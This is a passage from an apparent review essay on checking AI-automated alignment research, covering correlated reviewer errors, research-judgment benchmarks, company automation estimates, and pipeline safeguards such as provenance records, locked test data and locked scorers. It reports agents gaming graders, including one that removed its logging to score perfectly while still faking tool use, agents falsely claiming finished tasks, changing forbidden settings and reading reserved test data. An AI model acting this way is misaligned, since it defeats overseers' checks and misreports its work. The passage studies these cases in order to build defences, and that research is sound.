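| 100 | Effectively none | 0.2% | 10.0% |

Testing the reviewers one at a time can't distinguish these cases. Testing them in pairs would rule out unrelated misses, but the other two cases would still look identical because any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.44 in both. That level is realistic, since Hossain and colleagues found an average of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, although their models were choosing between responses and not reviewing research.

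To find out which case applies, somebody has to know where the errors are. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with help from agents. The result would still be approximate, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

The table also suggests that money for review is better spent on a different kind of reviewer than on more of the same kind. In the last column, increasing the number of reviewers from two to ten lowers the share of surviving errors only from 11.1% to 10.0%. Adding one reviewer of a different kind, who catches half of the errors that the model family can't detect, would cut it to 5%. A human expert may be able to fill this role, unless training on human approval has left mostly errors that people also miss.

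### Replies to the argument

One reply is to give agents the work that can be measured and leave the rest to people. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points to "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can verify as a number. Examples include auditing games and making a model resist jailbreaks. Even an untrusted AI can do such work, which would give people more time to describe threats, design metrics and interpret surprising results.

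The ten-failures project supports this view, since its agents improved scores on benchmarks they had not optimized for. When Anthropic introduced the project, it called the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" to measure, but noted that benchmarks and audit tools can quantify common failures. frmsaul accepts that people must still choose which metrics are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Delegation gives people more time for those judgments but doesn't improve how well they make them.

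Human researchers might not do any better, since they also share assumptions, methods and biases, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument that AI makes matters worse holds only if the extra hidden errors in AI research outweigh the extra checking that cheap AI labor makes possible. Nobody has measured either quantity for alignment research. AI mistakes are unfamiliar, which could even help in some cases. If people and models miss different things, a mixed team will catch more than either would alone, as long as people have time to look.

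Another possible reply is that companies can release a model gradually, learn from minor failures, and correct an assessment before anything terrible happens. This should work for faults that show up in ordinary use, such as telling users what they want to hear. It is much less reassuring for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm, which is the case the paper is about.

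Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies and think both are incomplete. Researchers could train agents on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and hope that the skill transfers to judgments nobody can check. But they couldn't confirm the transfer without the missing answers. Researchers could instead use scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgment into parts that people can handle. In a debate, for example, two AI agents argue about a claim and a person decides only the point that would settle the dispute. Some of these smaller judgments would still be difficult, and there is no good existing method for combining uncertain conclusions that share assumptions.

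They do suggest practical ways to test these remedies. Researchers could use projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so people know the results but the model doesn't. They could also have non-experts supervise work that experts can grade. Either method would provide a ground truth for at least some research judgments.

### Whether models can judge research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one such judgment in *TASTE* by measuring how often a model prefers the same AI safety proposal as an experienced researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions, which it had mostly derived from proposals by people in Anthropic's fellowship program. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then rated the proposals from 1 to 5.

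Four researchers rated the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, which took about ten minutes per proposal in total. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher felt strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. The final test has 92 pairs, each with one researcher's preference as the correct answer.

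Other researchers agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Baig and colleagues conclude that only Fable 5 did better than chance, by a narrow margin.

Even that may overstate the result. On 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. If all 19 models tested were guessing independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The spread of scores therefore looks much like what guessing would produce. The earlier hospital example showed the same selection effect with 100 diagnostic models.

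Other results suggest that Fable 5 has some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is hard to explain by luck. It must therefore have done very badly on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

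The human figure of 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, and only from pairs chosen because one person found them easy to separate. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time across all ratings and 68% of the time on ratings made with strong confidence. Requiring a large difference in scores raised agreement further. The models had no discussion partner, and a single researcher working alone on ordinary pairs might do little better than they did.

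Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures agreement with experts and can't show who was right. If Bowkis and colleagues are correct that experts are systematically wrong about some of this research, a model that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The low initial agreement somewhat supports their claim that such judgments are hard, but it doesn't show that people share a bias. If anything, it suggests that they make different mistakes.

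Models have a much better record on research that has a score. In the weak-to-strong and ten-failures projects, the agents' best methods outscored the human researchers' methods. A company could easily take such results as evidence that its model has good research judgment in general, and then rely on the model for questions more like those in TASTE.

*SoundnessBench*, a test outside AI safety, asked 12 leading models to judge whether 1,099 machine-learning proposals were scientifically sound, and compared their verdicts with scores from real reviewers. The models frequently approved weak proposals. When instructed to be harsher, they mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected sound ones, so asking a model to be strict doesn't make it a reliable reviewer.

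Models also have trouble proposing research that experts expect to succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The quality of the writing is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the idea, which makes these proposals hard to review quickly. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models had not found good directions that people overlooked.

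### Models that help with their own evaluation

AI companies already use models in the work that determines whether those models are safe. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses, in a section on evaluation integrity, that Anthropic used the model to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations. Anthropic recognized that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own tests. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, but said it was investing in safeguards to reduce its reliance on the model for this work.

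This can cause trouble even when the model is aligned. Suppose a bug in the grading code makes a test count some dangerous answers as failures to answer. The model that repairs the code may leave the bug in place because it misunderstands the format in the same way as the engineer who wrote the code. The test then runs without errors but understates the danger. Trust in the model's intentions wouldn't reveal this mistake, and some of that trust comes from tests that the model helped to repair.

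There is still a good case for letting models repair evaluation code. Evaluations contain ordinary bugs, and a capable model can probably find many that a rushed engineer would miss. People could reduce the risk by testing the repaired code on answers whose correct grades they already know. A different model could also review the changes, but it might share some of the first model's blind spots.

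Critics have raised a related objection to the evaluation of Claude Opus 4.8. Its evaluators are largely models from its own family, and they also supply judgments, so preference leakage or shared mistakes could raise the scores. The risk is small where a fixed rule decides the result, such as whether a program deleted a file, and much greater where the judge must decide whether the model was manipulative in a long conversation.

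As with Petri, people would have to rate a sample of the conversations to find out how far off the judge's scores are, even if the judge came from another company.

The grader also has to be hard for the model it grades to game. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it matches the behavior of the Arcadia agents that kept resubmitting a blog post until an LLM judge gave it a high score.

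### How companies rate their own automation

The same difficulty affects estimates of how much AI research is already done by AI. These estimates matter for safety because they indicate how quickly more powerful systems may arrive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Those companies have an interest in what the evidence shows.

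In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so one model's ratings affect how much of the work is credited to a closely related model.

If the rating model tended to credit Claude for work that people led, it should have done so in February too, when people led nearly all the work. The February figure was under 1%, so the model wrongly credited Claude with at most about 1% of that work. A constant bias of this kind can't explain a rise to 26%. The bias could have grown, though, if Anthropic changed the rating model or if Claude began to leave more detailed records of its contributions. People could test this by rating a random sample of projects from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

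Even if the ratings were accurate, the meaning of the percentage would be unclear. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because AI changes which work a company does. The comment predates the 26% estimate, but the objection applies to it. Suppose people lead 100 projects a month, and Claude then takes on 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, while people lead as many as before. The company might have gained very little, or a great deal if some of those projects turned out to matter.

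Researchers also disagree about how much productivity gains speed up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, responds to Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall AI progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift is the fourfold one in the title, employees would have to become about 40 times as productive to double progress. Redwood Research guesses that making everyone's work about five times as fast would be enough. A fourfold gain would then nearly double the pace of AI progress, so Redwood Research doubts that Anthropic's employees had gained that much. It considers better measurement "hard but doable".

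In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Such an estimate requires judging whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed. If a model makes either judgment, the estimate depends on the model's accuracy, and having people check a small sample would show how much the model's errors affect it.

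Grading mistakes would have to be severe to account for the whole increase. Suppose the true success rate stayed at 23%, and the grader made no mistakes in March. To report 46% in October, it would have to pass 30% of the failed tasks:

$$0.23 + 0.77 \times 0.30 \approx 0.46$$

A mild tendency to approve bad work couldn't produce errors on this scale. They would be easier to imagine if the grader accepted the agents' own accounts of their work, given how often GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible tasks.

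A more ordinary explanation for part of the rise is that the mix of tasks changed. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they learn what agents are good at. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. If these were the only two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. Giving the March and October agents the same tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate.

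OpenAI's earlier figures have similar limits. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of three days of agent work for each human day measures running time, and that OpenAI had not shown a matching increase in scientific output. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds a day to the total. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

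Those interventions are part of OpenAI's stated safeguard. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said that its staff still choose the research agenda and which findings to follow up, and that people decide when to expand, halt or release a system. This keeps people responsible for the important decisions but doesn't ensure that they have independent information, since an agent may have run the experiment, chosen which results to mention and written the summary they read. The safeguard is stronger if people sometimes check the original outputs, especially when the summary contains good news.

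### What outside reviewers can check

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. An outside reviewer has less reason to want the model released and may question assumptions that the company's staff share. By reading a risk report, the reviewer can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the report omits a plausible way for the model to cause harm, and whether it treats related experiments as independent.

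Checking the evidence itself is much harder. If Opus 4.6 had left a bug in the evaluation code, the report would contain sound reasoning based on a wrong number. To find the bug, reviewers would need the code, a record of the model's changes and some of the original answers. They might also need to rerun the tests on the model. If they used another Claude model to review this material, they would bring back some of the shared errors that an outside review is supposed to avoid.

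METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI accelerated Anthropic's research and development in October 2026, so the company's own ratings are no longer the only estimate of its pace. The two estimates are less independent of each other if METR started from Anthropic's data than if it collected its own.

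## Checks enforced while the pipeline runs

An outside reviewer usually sees a project after its errors have had time to spread. A check inside the pipeline can stop an error when it happens, as long as someone foresaw the error and wrote code to enforce the rule against it. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project that had sensible rules but no code to enforce them.

Meiklejohn, who has a PhD and years of experience in systems research, wanted a tool that could identify the band Goose's songs during a live show. He gave a program built from language models a goal, a collection of recordings and a set of rules. The program proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, interpreted the results and chose what to try next without asking for approval. He called each sustained run a notebook, and he abandoned the first two.

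### Two abandoned notebooks

In the first notebook, the program trained classifiers to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. It divided pairs of recordings at random between training and testing. No pair was in both sets, so the program reported a clean split. But performance A could be paired with B in training and with C in testing, so a classifier could score well by recognizing A from training. Correcting the split lowered the audio-only classifier's score, although some useful signal remained.

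The program then built a detector for improvisation, meaning passages where the band leaves a song's written structure. When the start of those passages was unknown, the program treated the first and last 90 seconds of a track as composed and everything between as improvised. Meiklejohn had it test the detector on 44 performances that hadn't been used to set the detector's cutoffs. Six were too short, and on the other 38 the detector repeatedly misclassified changes within composed music as improvisation. He had already described the detector on a public web page, as he recounts in *Science at LLM Speed* (2026).

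The second notebook started on April 30, 2026, with a written method meant to prevent a repeat. It banned the blanket 90-second rule and required boundaries chosen for each song. The first implementation used 90 seconds anyway, and later analyses reused measurements cut at those points. The method also reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for a final test. While the program was still choosing its method, its analyses opened 22 of them. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from reading them.

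On May 4, Meiklejohn told the program to delete every file from the first notebook, and two days later he abandoned the second. An inventory on May 17 found 1,120 generated files from the abandoned work in storage outside the project folder. A later notebook had loaded 131 of them to calculate a numerical cutoff. Removing those files changed the cutoff only slightly and did not materially change the affected results, but he could establish this only after finding the files and redoing the calculation.

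This is one person's account of his own project, and it gives no before-and-after scores for the faulty split. It is still useful because it records the rules and how the code departed from them.

### Written rules and enforced ones

Each failure broke an instruction that the program had in writing. Meiklejohn concludes that an instruction can describe a safeguard but "cannot enforce one".

Written rules do have some effect. In the small preliminary experiments for BaitBench, agents cheated far less often when the prompt explicitly banned it. But the protection can be narrow, as *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) shows. It tested an agent that could change its own settings, six of which were off limits. Some requests named a forbidden setting, while others described only the effect the user wanted. The table shows how often the agent changed a forbidden setting:

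| Prohibition in the prompt | Request names the setting | Request describes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Lists the six settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Lists the effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prohibition worked only on requests that were worded similarly. With both prohibitions in the prompt, the agent still made 4 forbidden changes in 36 attempts, compared with 12 in the same run without them. The alternative was a limit that the software enforced whenever the agent tried to save a change. This limit did little to obstruct legitimate work, since permitted changes went through about as often with it (22 of 35 and 20 of 32) as without any restriction (21 of 36).

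*1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven research tasks, gives agents written rules and enforces them after the run by auditing the agents' logs and files and disqualifying runs that broke the rules. This is adequate for a benchmark whose runs last at most two hours. In a project like Meiklejohn's, the program would already have built further experiments on the invalid result by the time of an audit.

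### No performance or person on both sides

The faulty pair split is the easiest of these errors to stop. The pipeline assigns each performance to training or testing before it forms any pairs, then refuses to train unless

$$G_{\text{train}} \cap G_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

where the two sets contain the identifiers of all the performances used on each side. The hospital would do the same with patients.

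Splitting pairs at random almost guarantees that a performance in the test set also appears in training. Suppose each performance belongs to five pairs and a fifth of all pairs go to the test set. A performance in a test pair is then absent from training only if its other four pairs also went to the test set, and the probability of that is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The check takes almost no computing time, but a proper split loses data. If 80% of performances go to training, about 64% of all possible pairs have both members in the training set and 4% have both in the test set. The pipeline has to discard the remaining 32%, which have one member in each set.

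An assertion also can't detect the same performance stored under two names. In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), Meiklejohn notes that a single Goose show may exist as a commercial download, an archive recording, a stream capture and an MP3 conversion, each with a different file fingerprint. The pipeline needs a separate search for near-duplicates. Somebody also has to choose the right unit for splitting the data. Two songs from the same night share a venue, crowd and sound mix, so a claim about new shows requires keeping each show entirely on one side of the split.

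### Reserved data that the program can't open

Meiklejohn would protect the 25 reserved recordings by making them inaccessible until a logged release step. Some systems already block access. *Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system of agents that fine-tune small language models. Its training agent is confined to a part of the file system that doesn't contain the test data or answers. The ten-failures study used separate user accounts for the same purpose. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) was told not to read the folders of earlier runs, but nothing blocked it. The second notebook had the same weakness.

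The release log in Meiklejohn's rebuilt system permanently records which recognizer version and scoring policy were exposed to each evaluation. This matters because an opened show is still useful for debugging or for an unrelated question, but it can't independently confirm the recognizer tested on it or any descendant that inherited a decision based on the result. Deleting the score or handing the work to a different agent doesn't restore the show's independence.

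For a small project, the main drawback of holding back shows is that the developers can't use them to diagnose mistakes, and each show can serve as an unseen test only once. Future concerts avoid part of this problem, since no program can read a recording that doesn't exist yet. At a show on August 13, 2026, the rebuilt system named the right song at least once during 10 of 12 performances. It also switched songs three times when it shouldn't have. Because the record is incomplete, Meiklejohn doesn't treat the result as an accuracy score.

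Locking the test items does not stop an agent from training a model against the code that grades the answers. SAGE's agents could read the evaluation code, and on IFBench, a test of following unusual instructions, one built a training reward from the benchmark's own answer-checking library. The trained model scored 0.290 after one round, compared with 0.147 for an agent without SAGE's accumulated experience. Zhao and colleagues present this as a good strategy, and it broke none of their rules. But because the model had practiced against the code that would grade it, its score is weaker evidence that it can follow unfamiliar kinds of instructions.

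There is little direct evidence on whether a lock helps. Experiments with hidden validation splits on MLE-bench gave mixed results, and they measured how well agents chose a submission, not how often they opened forbidden files.

### Recording where files came from

A provenance record logs where each label, file and number came from and what the pipeline used it for. It could have flagged all 131 files as soon as the later notebook tried to load them. Under Meiklejohn's rule, a generated file inherits the role of its sources. If test audio contributed to a threshold, the threshold counts as test data, even though its file contains only a number.

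Without this record, he could not fully reconstruct what had gone wrong. Some of the 1,120 files contained values derived from the leaked split, while others depended on the 90-second rule. The surviving audit doesn't include a count for each group.

Ding and colleagues point out that tools for tracking experiments are mature but rely on the agent to write the record and reconcile it with the results, which agents rarely do on their own. Software can instead keep the record by watching the agent work. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that does this and marks each file as current, stale or unverified. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks files within the operating system. In a controlled test, it reconstructed the path from one program through a renamed file to an unrelated program in all 30 runs. The test covered only the period in which the operating system kept the file's entry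 in memory, so it doesn't show whether Agent-Warden could trace Meiklejohn's leftovers, which sat in storage for more than a week.

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, describes a pipeline for analyzing X-ray observations that makes provenance a condition for reporting a number. A validator rejects an agent's report unless each number appears in the recorded output of an approved analysis tool or in the original request, or comes with its location in a cited paper. Numbers that an agent computed in a command-line session don't count. In one test run, an agent calculated two of the 14 requested quantities that way, using a fit that lacked a background correction, and the final report listed both as not measured. The rule's main drawback is that it also excludes correct results computed in a command-line session.

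A number can pass the validator and still be wrong or misleading. A trusted, human-written tool in Zhou's pipeline dropped the data from one of the telescope's three detectors, and a person had to report the bug. In another analysis, the pipeline found a correlation of 0.947 between the polarization and the energy spectrum of X-rays from several sources. Two of the 24 points came from a source whose spectrum looked more energetic than it was because intervening material had absorbed part of its light. Every number had a valid origin, but the pipeline did not detect the problem. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) notes that a standard provenance record shows what a system runs but not "why a research claim is correct".

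Meiklejohn also found a flaw in one of his own checks, which compared a stored value with one recalculated from a cached file. The two values matched, but both came from the same contaminated computation, so the match showed only that they were consistent with each other.

### A check on the origin of labels

A provenance record can prevent circular validation if the pipeline consults it before releasing a score. In the following sketch, `made_from` lists everything that went into an item, including any model that produced it:

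```
function ancestors(item, record):
    found = empty set
    waiting = [item]
    while waiting is not empty:
        x = remove one item from waiting
        if x is in found: continue
        if x is not in record:
            REJECT SCORE: "unknown origin", x
        add x to found
        add everything in record[x].made_from to waiting
    return found

function check_labels(model_under_test, test_labels, record):
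    related = models in ancestors(model_under_test, record)
    for each label in test_labels:
        shared = ancestors(label, record) ∩ related
        if shared is not empty:
            REJECT SCORE: "circular label", label, shared
    return "labels passed"
```

The set `related` contains the model under test and the models whose outputs helped to train it. The check rejects any label that one of these models wrote or influenced. The pipeline would therefore withhold the score of the hospital's student model, which didn't write the test labels but learned from the model that did. The same function could check an LLM judge's verdicts.

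The check rejects labels of unknown origin because an agent could otherwise pass by leaving out an entry. The hospital would have to log every label, including whether the doctor saw a model's suggestion before making the diagnosis. The check would also reject labels from a model whose only link to the one under test is that both started from the same public base model. A team might allow those labels and accept some risk that the two models share errors.

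Even if the check passed, the labels could still be wrong, and their errors could still be related to the model's, because models can share mistakes without any recorded connection. The case for such a check rests on measurements of how circular labels distort scores. It is unknown how many bad scores the check would stop in practice.

### Comparing the code with the written method

Stopping the 90-second rule requires comparing the method with the code. SAGE automates a limited version of this comparison. Its agents declare the stages of training in a plan, and a program then looks for extra training runs, apparent access to protected files, and exact copies of protected test items in the training data. On a mathematics benchmark, the system abandoned 6 of 26 attempts, all because an agent had repeated its training without authorization. The comparison therefore catches real departures from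 a plan, but each abandoned attempt discards a training run that can last hours. Zhao and colleagues call the checks guardrails rather than a complete proof of isolation, because the program ignores ambiguous cases.

A fixed 90 seconds would be harder to catch, since it is a plausible number in otherwise working code. Zhou measured how well checks find errors of this sort by planting 65 defects in analysis tools. Each altered tool first went through automatic checks, such as running its tests twice and scanning for phrases that often accompany invented values. If it passed, a model from a different company than the usual author's reviewed the code:

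| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | – |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Hidden constant or incomplete input | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Missing tests or documentation | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Other defects the automatic checks can't see | 6 | 0 | 6 |

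The automatic checks stopped 18 defects, and the reviewer stopped 46 of the other 47. The automatic checks caught none of the ten hidden constants and incomplete inputs. Tests caught a wrong result only when somebody had written a test for that error. For SetScope, a very simple test could stop the run if every song has the same boundaries.

The reviewer's success somewhat overstates its ability, because eleven of the wrong results came from objections it had raised during earlier work and were therefore the kind of error it was known to notice. It also rejected 40 of 69 changes in which Zhou had planted no defect, mostly because it considered their tests inadequate. Many of those objections identified real weaknesses, but they still added time and expense. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the code, the median attempt to produce one tool cost $82 and took almost two hours, and three of ten attempts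 ended without an approved tool. A cheaper coding model reduced the median cost to $6.50. The eight models Zhou tried as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 defects, and those that caught the most also rejected the most changes with no planted defect.

A check that targets the wrong thing can itself cause harm. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026), Meiklejohn describes an automatic gate he built to slow down coding agents on an app he runs. It approved the paperwork, missed every real bug and then blocked him from undoing a faulty update during an outage.

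Even a perfect match between code and method doesn't show that the method is right. If the plan in the second notebook had specified 90-second boundaries, the code would have matched it and still labeled several minutes of composed music as improvisation. As Meiklejohn acknowledges, perfectly isolated test data wouldn't have helped either, because the measurement was wrong.

### Scoring outside the agent's reach

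The agent also shouldn't be able to change the checks or the scorer. Zhou cites an experiment in which a coding agent could modify its own software and was scored on how rarely its model faked using a tool. The scoring script detected fakes by looking for a marker that the agent's software wrote to a log. The agent removed the logging and got a perfect score, while the faking continued. In Zhou's own pipeline, the operating system keeps agents out of the folder containing the checks.

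Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, combine a locked scorer with rules on training data. Their system, SRO, post-trains small Qwen3 models on tasks from PostTrainBench. An agent first assembles a menu of datasets, data-generation methods and mixtures. A search then tries combinations from the menu in a fixed workflow, so the agent doesn't write new training code for each attempt. Since the menu has a standard form, software can check it:

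| Safeguard | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source checks | Reject datasets without the required answers or tests, and rows that contain HealthBench's grading criteria or identifying markers | Reworded test questions in a well-formed dataset |
| Rules for rewritten tasks | One step turns a training problem into a new one, and another answers it without seeing the original answer | Test questions that the generating model remembers |
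| Rules for corrections | Draw on the model's mistakes only from separate diagnostic data, and check corrections against that data's answers | Diagnostic data that overlap with the benchmark |
| Content digests | Store a fingerprint of every source, so others can verify exactly which data a run used | Whether those data were clean |
| Immutable evaluation | Prevents the agent from changing the scoring scripts and templates | Repeated scoring on the same test questions |

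Liu and colleagues do not measure whether these safeguards reduce contamination. When they removed the structured menu and its workflow, average scores fell by 11 to 14 points. But that experiment measured performance, and the removal changed how the agent searched as well as what the software checked. The competing systems had the same written rules without SRO's workflow, so the number of contaminated runs in each system would have been informative, but they do not report it.

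The safeguards also don't make the final score independent. During the search, SRO scores each trained model on half of the test questions (50 of 245 for HealthBench) and keeps the one with the highest average. It then reports that model's score on the full set, including the questions that guided the choice. If A is the score on the first half and F is the score on the full set, the score on the other half is roughly 2F − A:

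| Agent and model | During the search | Full set | Implied score on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.7B | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 4B | 54.0 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4, 1.7B | 40.9 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.4, 4B | 48.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 |

The implied scores average only about 0.4 points below the search scores, a plausible gap for a choice among 8 to 17 trials. Selection therefore can't explain SRO's lead, which reached 25.7 points over the best competing system in one setting. Contamination is harder to rule out, because a leaked dataset could raise the score on both halves. Liu and colleagues could test for it by planting reworded benchmark questions in some candidate datasets, much as Zhou planted defects in code, and counting how many of the questions reach training.

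## Checks on a finished result before it is reported

A reviewer can check a pipeline's result by reading the files the pipeline saved or by rerunning the experiment. Reading takes less work, and a language model can do it, so a research group could have a model audit every result before reporting it. How well the audit works depends on which files the model can read.

### Auditing the paper, the logs and the code

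Luo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 cases, half with the flaw and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. The model received instructions for finding that flaw, along with either the paper alone or the paper with the project's logs and code, and gave a yes-or-no answer.

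| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

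Detection from the paper alone was poor partly because of how the study was designed. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the original projects, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code to include the test set in the training set and altered the logs to match. They don't describe changing the papers, and if they didn't, the papers contained no evidence of the leak. Flaws added by hand may also be easier to spot in code than ones that arise naturally. The published prompt for detecting selective reporting ends with a question about data leakage, apparently a copying error, which may have lowered accuracy on selective reporting.

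Reading a paper can be enough to catch a flaw if the paper describes the faulty step. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models read a published paper on recognizing gestures for drone rescues and agreed that its evaluation did not support claims about people outside the dataset. The test covered only this paper, which human critics had already faulted, so it does not show how often the models would wrongly flag a sound paper.

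### How many flagged results are flawed

Half the cases in this experiment had the flaw. In practice the share is probably lower, which makes a flag much less reliable. If one result in ten is flawed, the share of flagged results that really are flawed is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.783}{0.1 \times 0.783 + 0.9 \times 0.30} \approx 0.22$$

If 100 of 1,000 results were flawed, the auditor would flag 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound ones. It would clear the other 652, of which 22 would be flawed. A flag therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 22%, and a clean verdict lowers it to about 3%.

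Checking for all four flaws increases the number of false alarms. If false alarms occur independently at the rates in the table, a sound result has a 77% chance of being flagged at least once.

An audit with this accuracy can't justify rejecting a result, but it can help people decide what to read first. They would find 78 of the 100 flawed results by reading the 348 that were flagged, compared with about 35 by reading 348 picked at random. *RSI-Master* (2026), which describes a system for autonomous model improvement, uses an audit this way. GPT-6 reads the experiment records, and human experts recheck every case of cheating it identifies. People should also read a random sample of the cleared results, because rechecking only the flagged ones doesn't show how many flawed results the auditor misses.

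Some apparent false alarms may be correct. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a model auditor on 74 reports meant to be free of errors. It flagged 12, and 8 of those flags identified real mistakes Dong had made in constructing the reports. The wording of the task also affects error rates. In a separate test on scientific code, the auditor flagged 68.7% of correct programs when the task described a whole research problem, and 36.0% when it described only the step the program had to perform. The narrower description also lowered the share of defective programs it caught, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Groups should therefore measure an auditor's error rates on their own projects, with the prompt they plan to use.

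### Newer auditors and better records

Luo and colleagues used a model from 2025, and newer ones do better when the records are well organized. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), Queen, Ciucă and colleagues describe a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning at every step. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying stars, altered 25 to exaggerate the results, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. They repeated this with five different sets of alterations. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of altered claims it found, was 0.965 when it had the full record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

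If both of those shares were 96.5%, the false-alarm rate would be 3.5%. With one claim in ten wrong, about 75% of flagged claims would then be wrong, well above 22%. But the task was easier, because each altered claim contradicted something in the record and the auditor only had to find the right entry. Comparing a report with its record could miss a leaky split, since the two can match even when the experiment is flawed.

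The same auditor did worse on the records of two other research agents, and one case showed why a record's organization matters. That agent's report originally warned that the agent had used one validation set both to choose a model and to evaluate it. Queen and colleagues deleted the warning, and all three auditors that checked this claim missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

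Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the full record and an audit agent to question, and averaged 3.5. The difference is large even with so few people, but it could come from the record, the agent or both.

In another case, an audit agent found a leak that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data for a protein-prediction task, despite instructions not to. The audit agent traced some saved predictions to that download and identified when the download happened. Queen and colleagues restored the project to an earlier point, blocked the source and reran the later work. They used the same audit agent to check the final models for leaks, so a second leak could have gone undetected if the agent missed it.

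*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that auditors from three model families all detected cheating in five runs where people had already found it. This is encouraging, but five detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%, and the cases were obvious.

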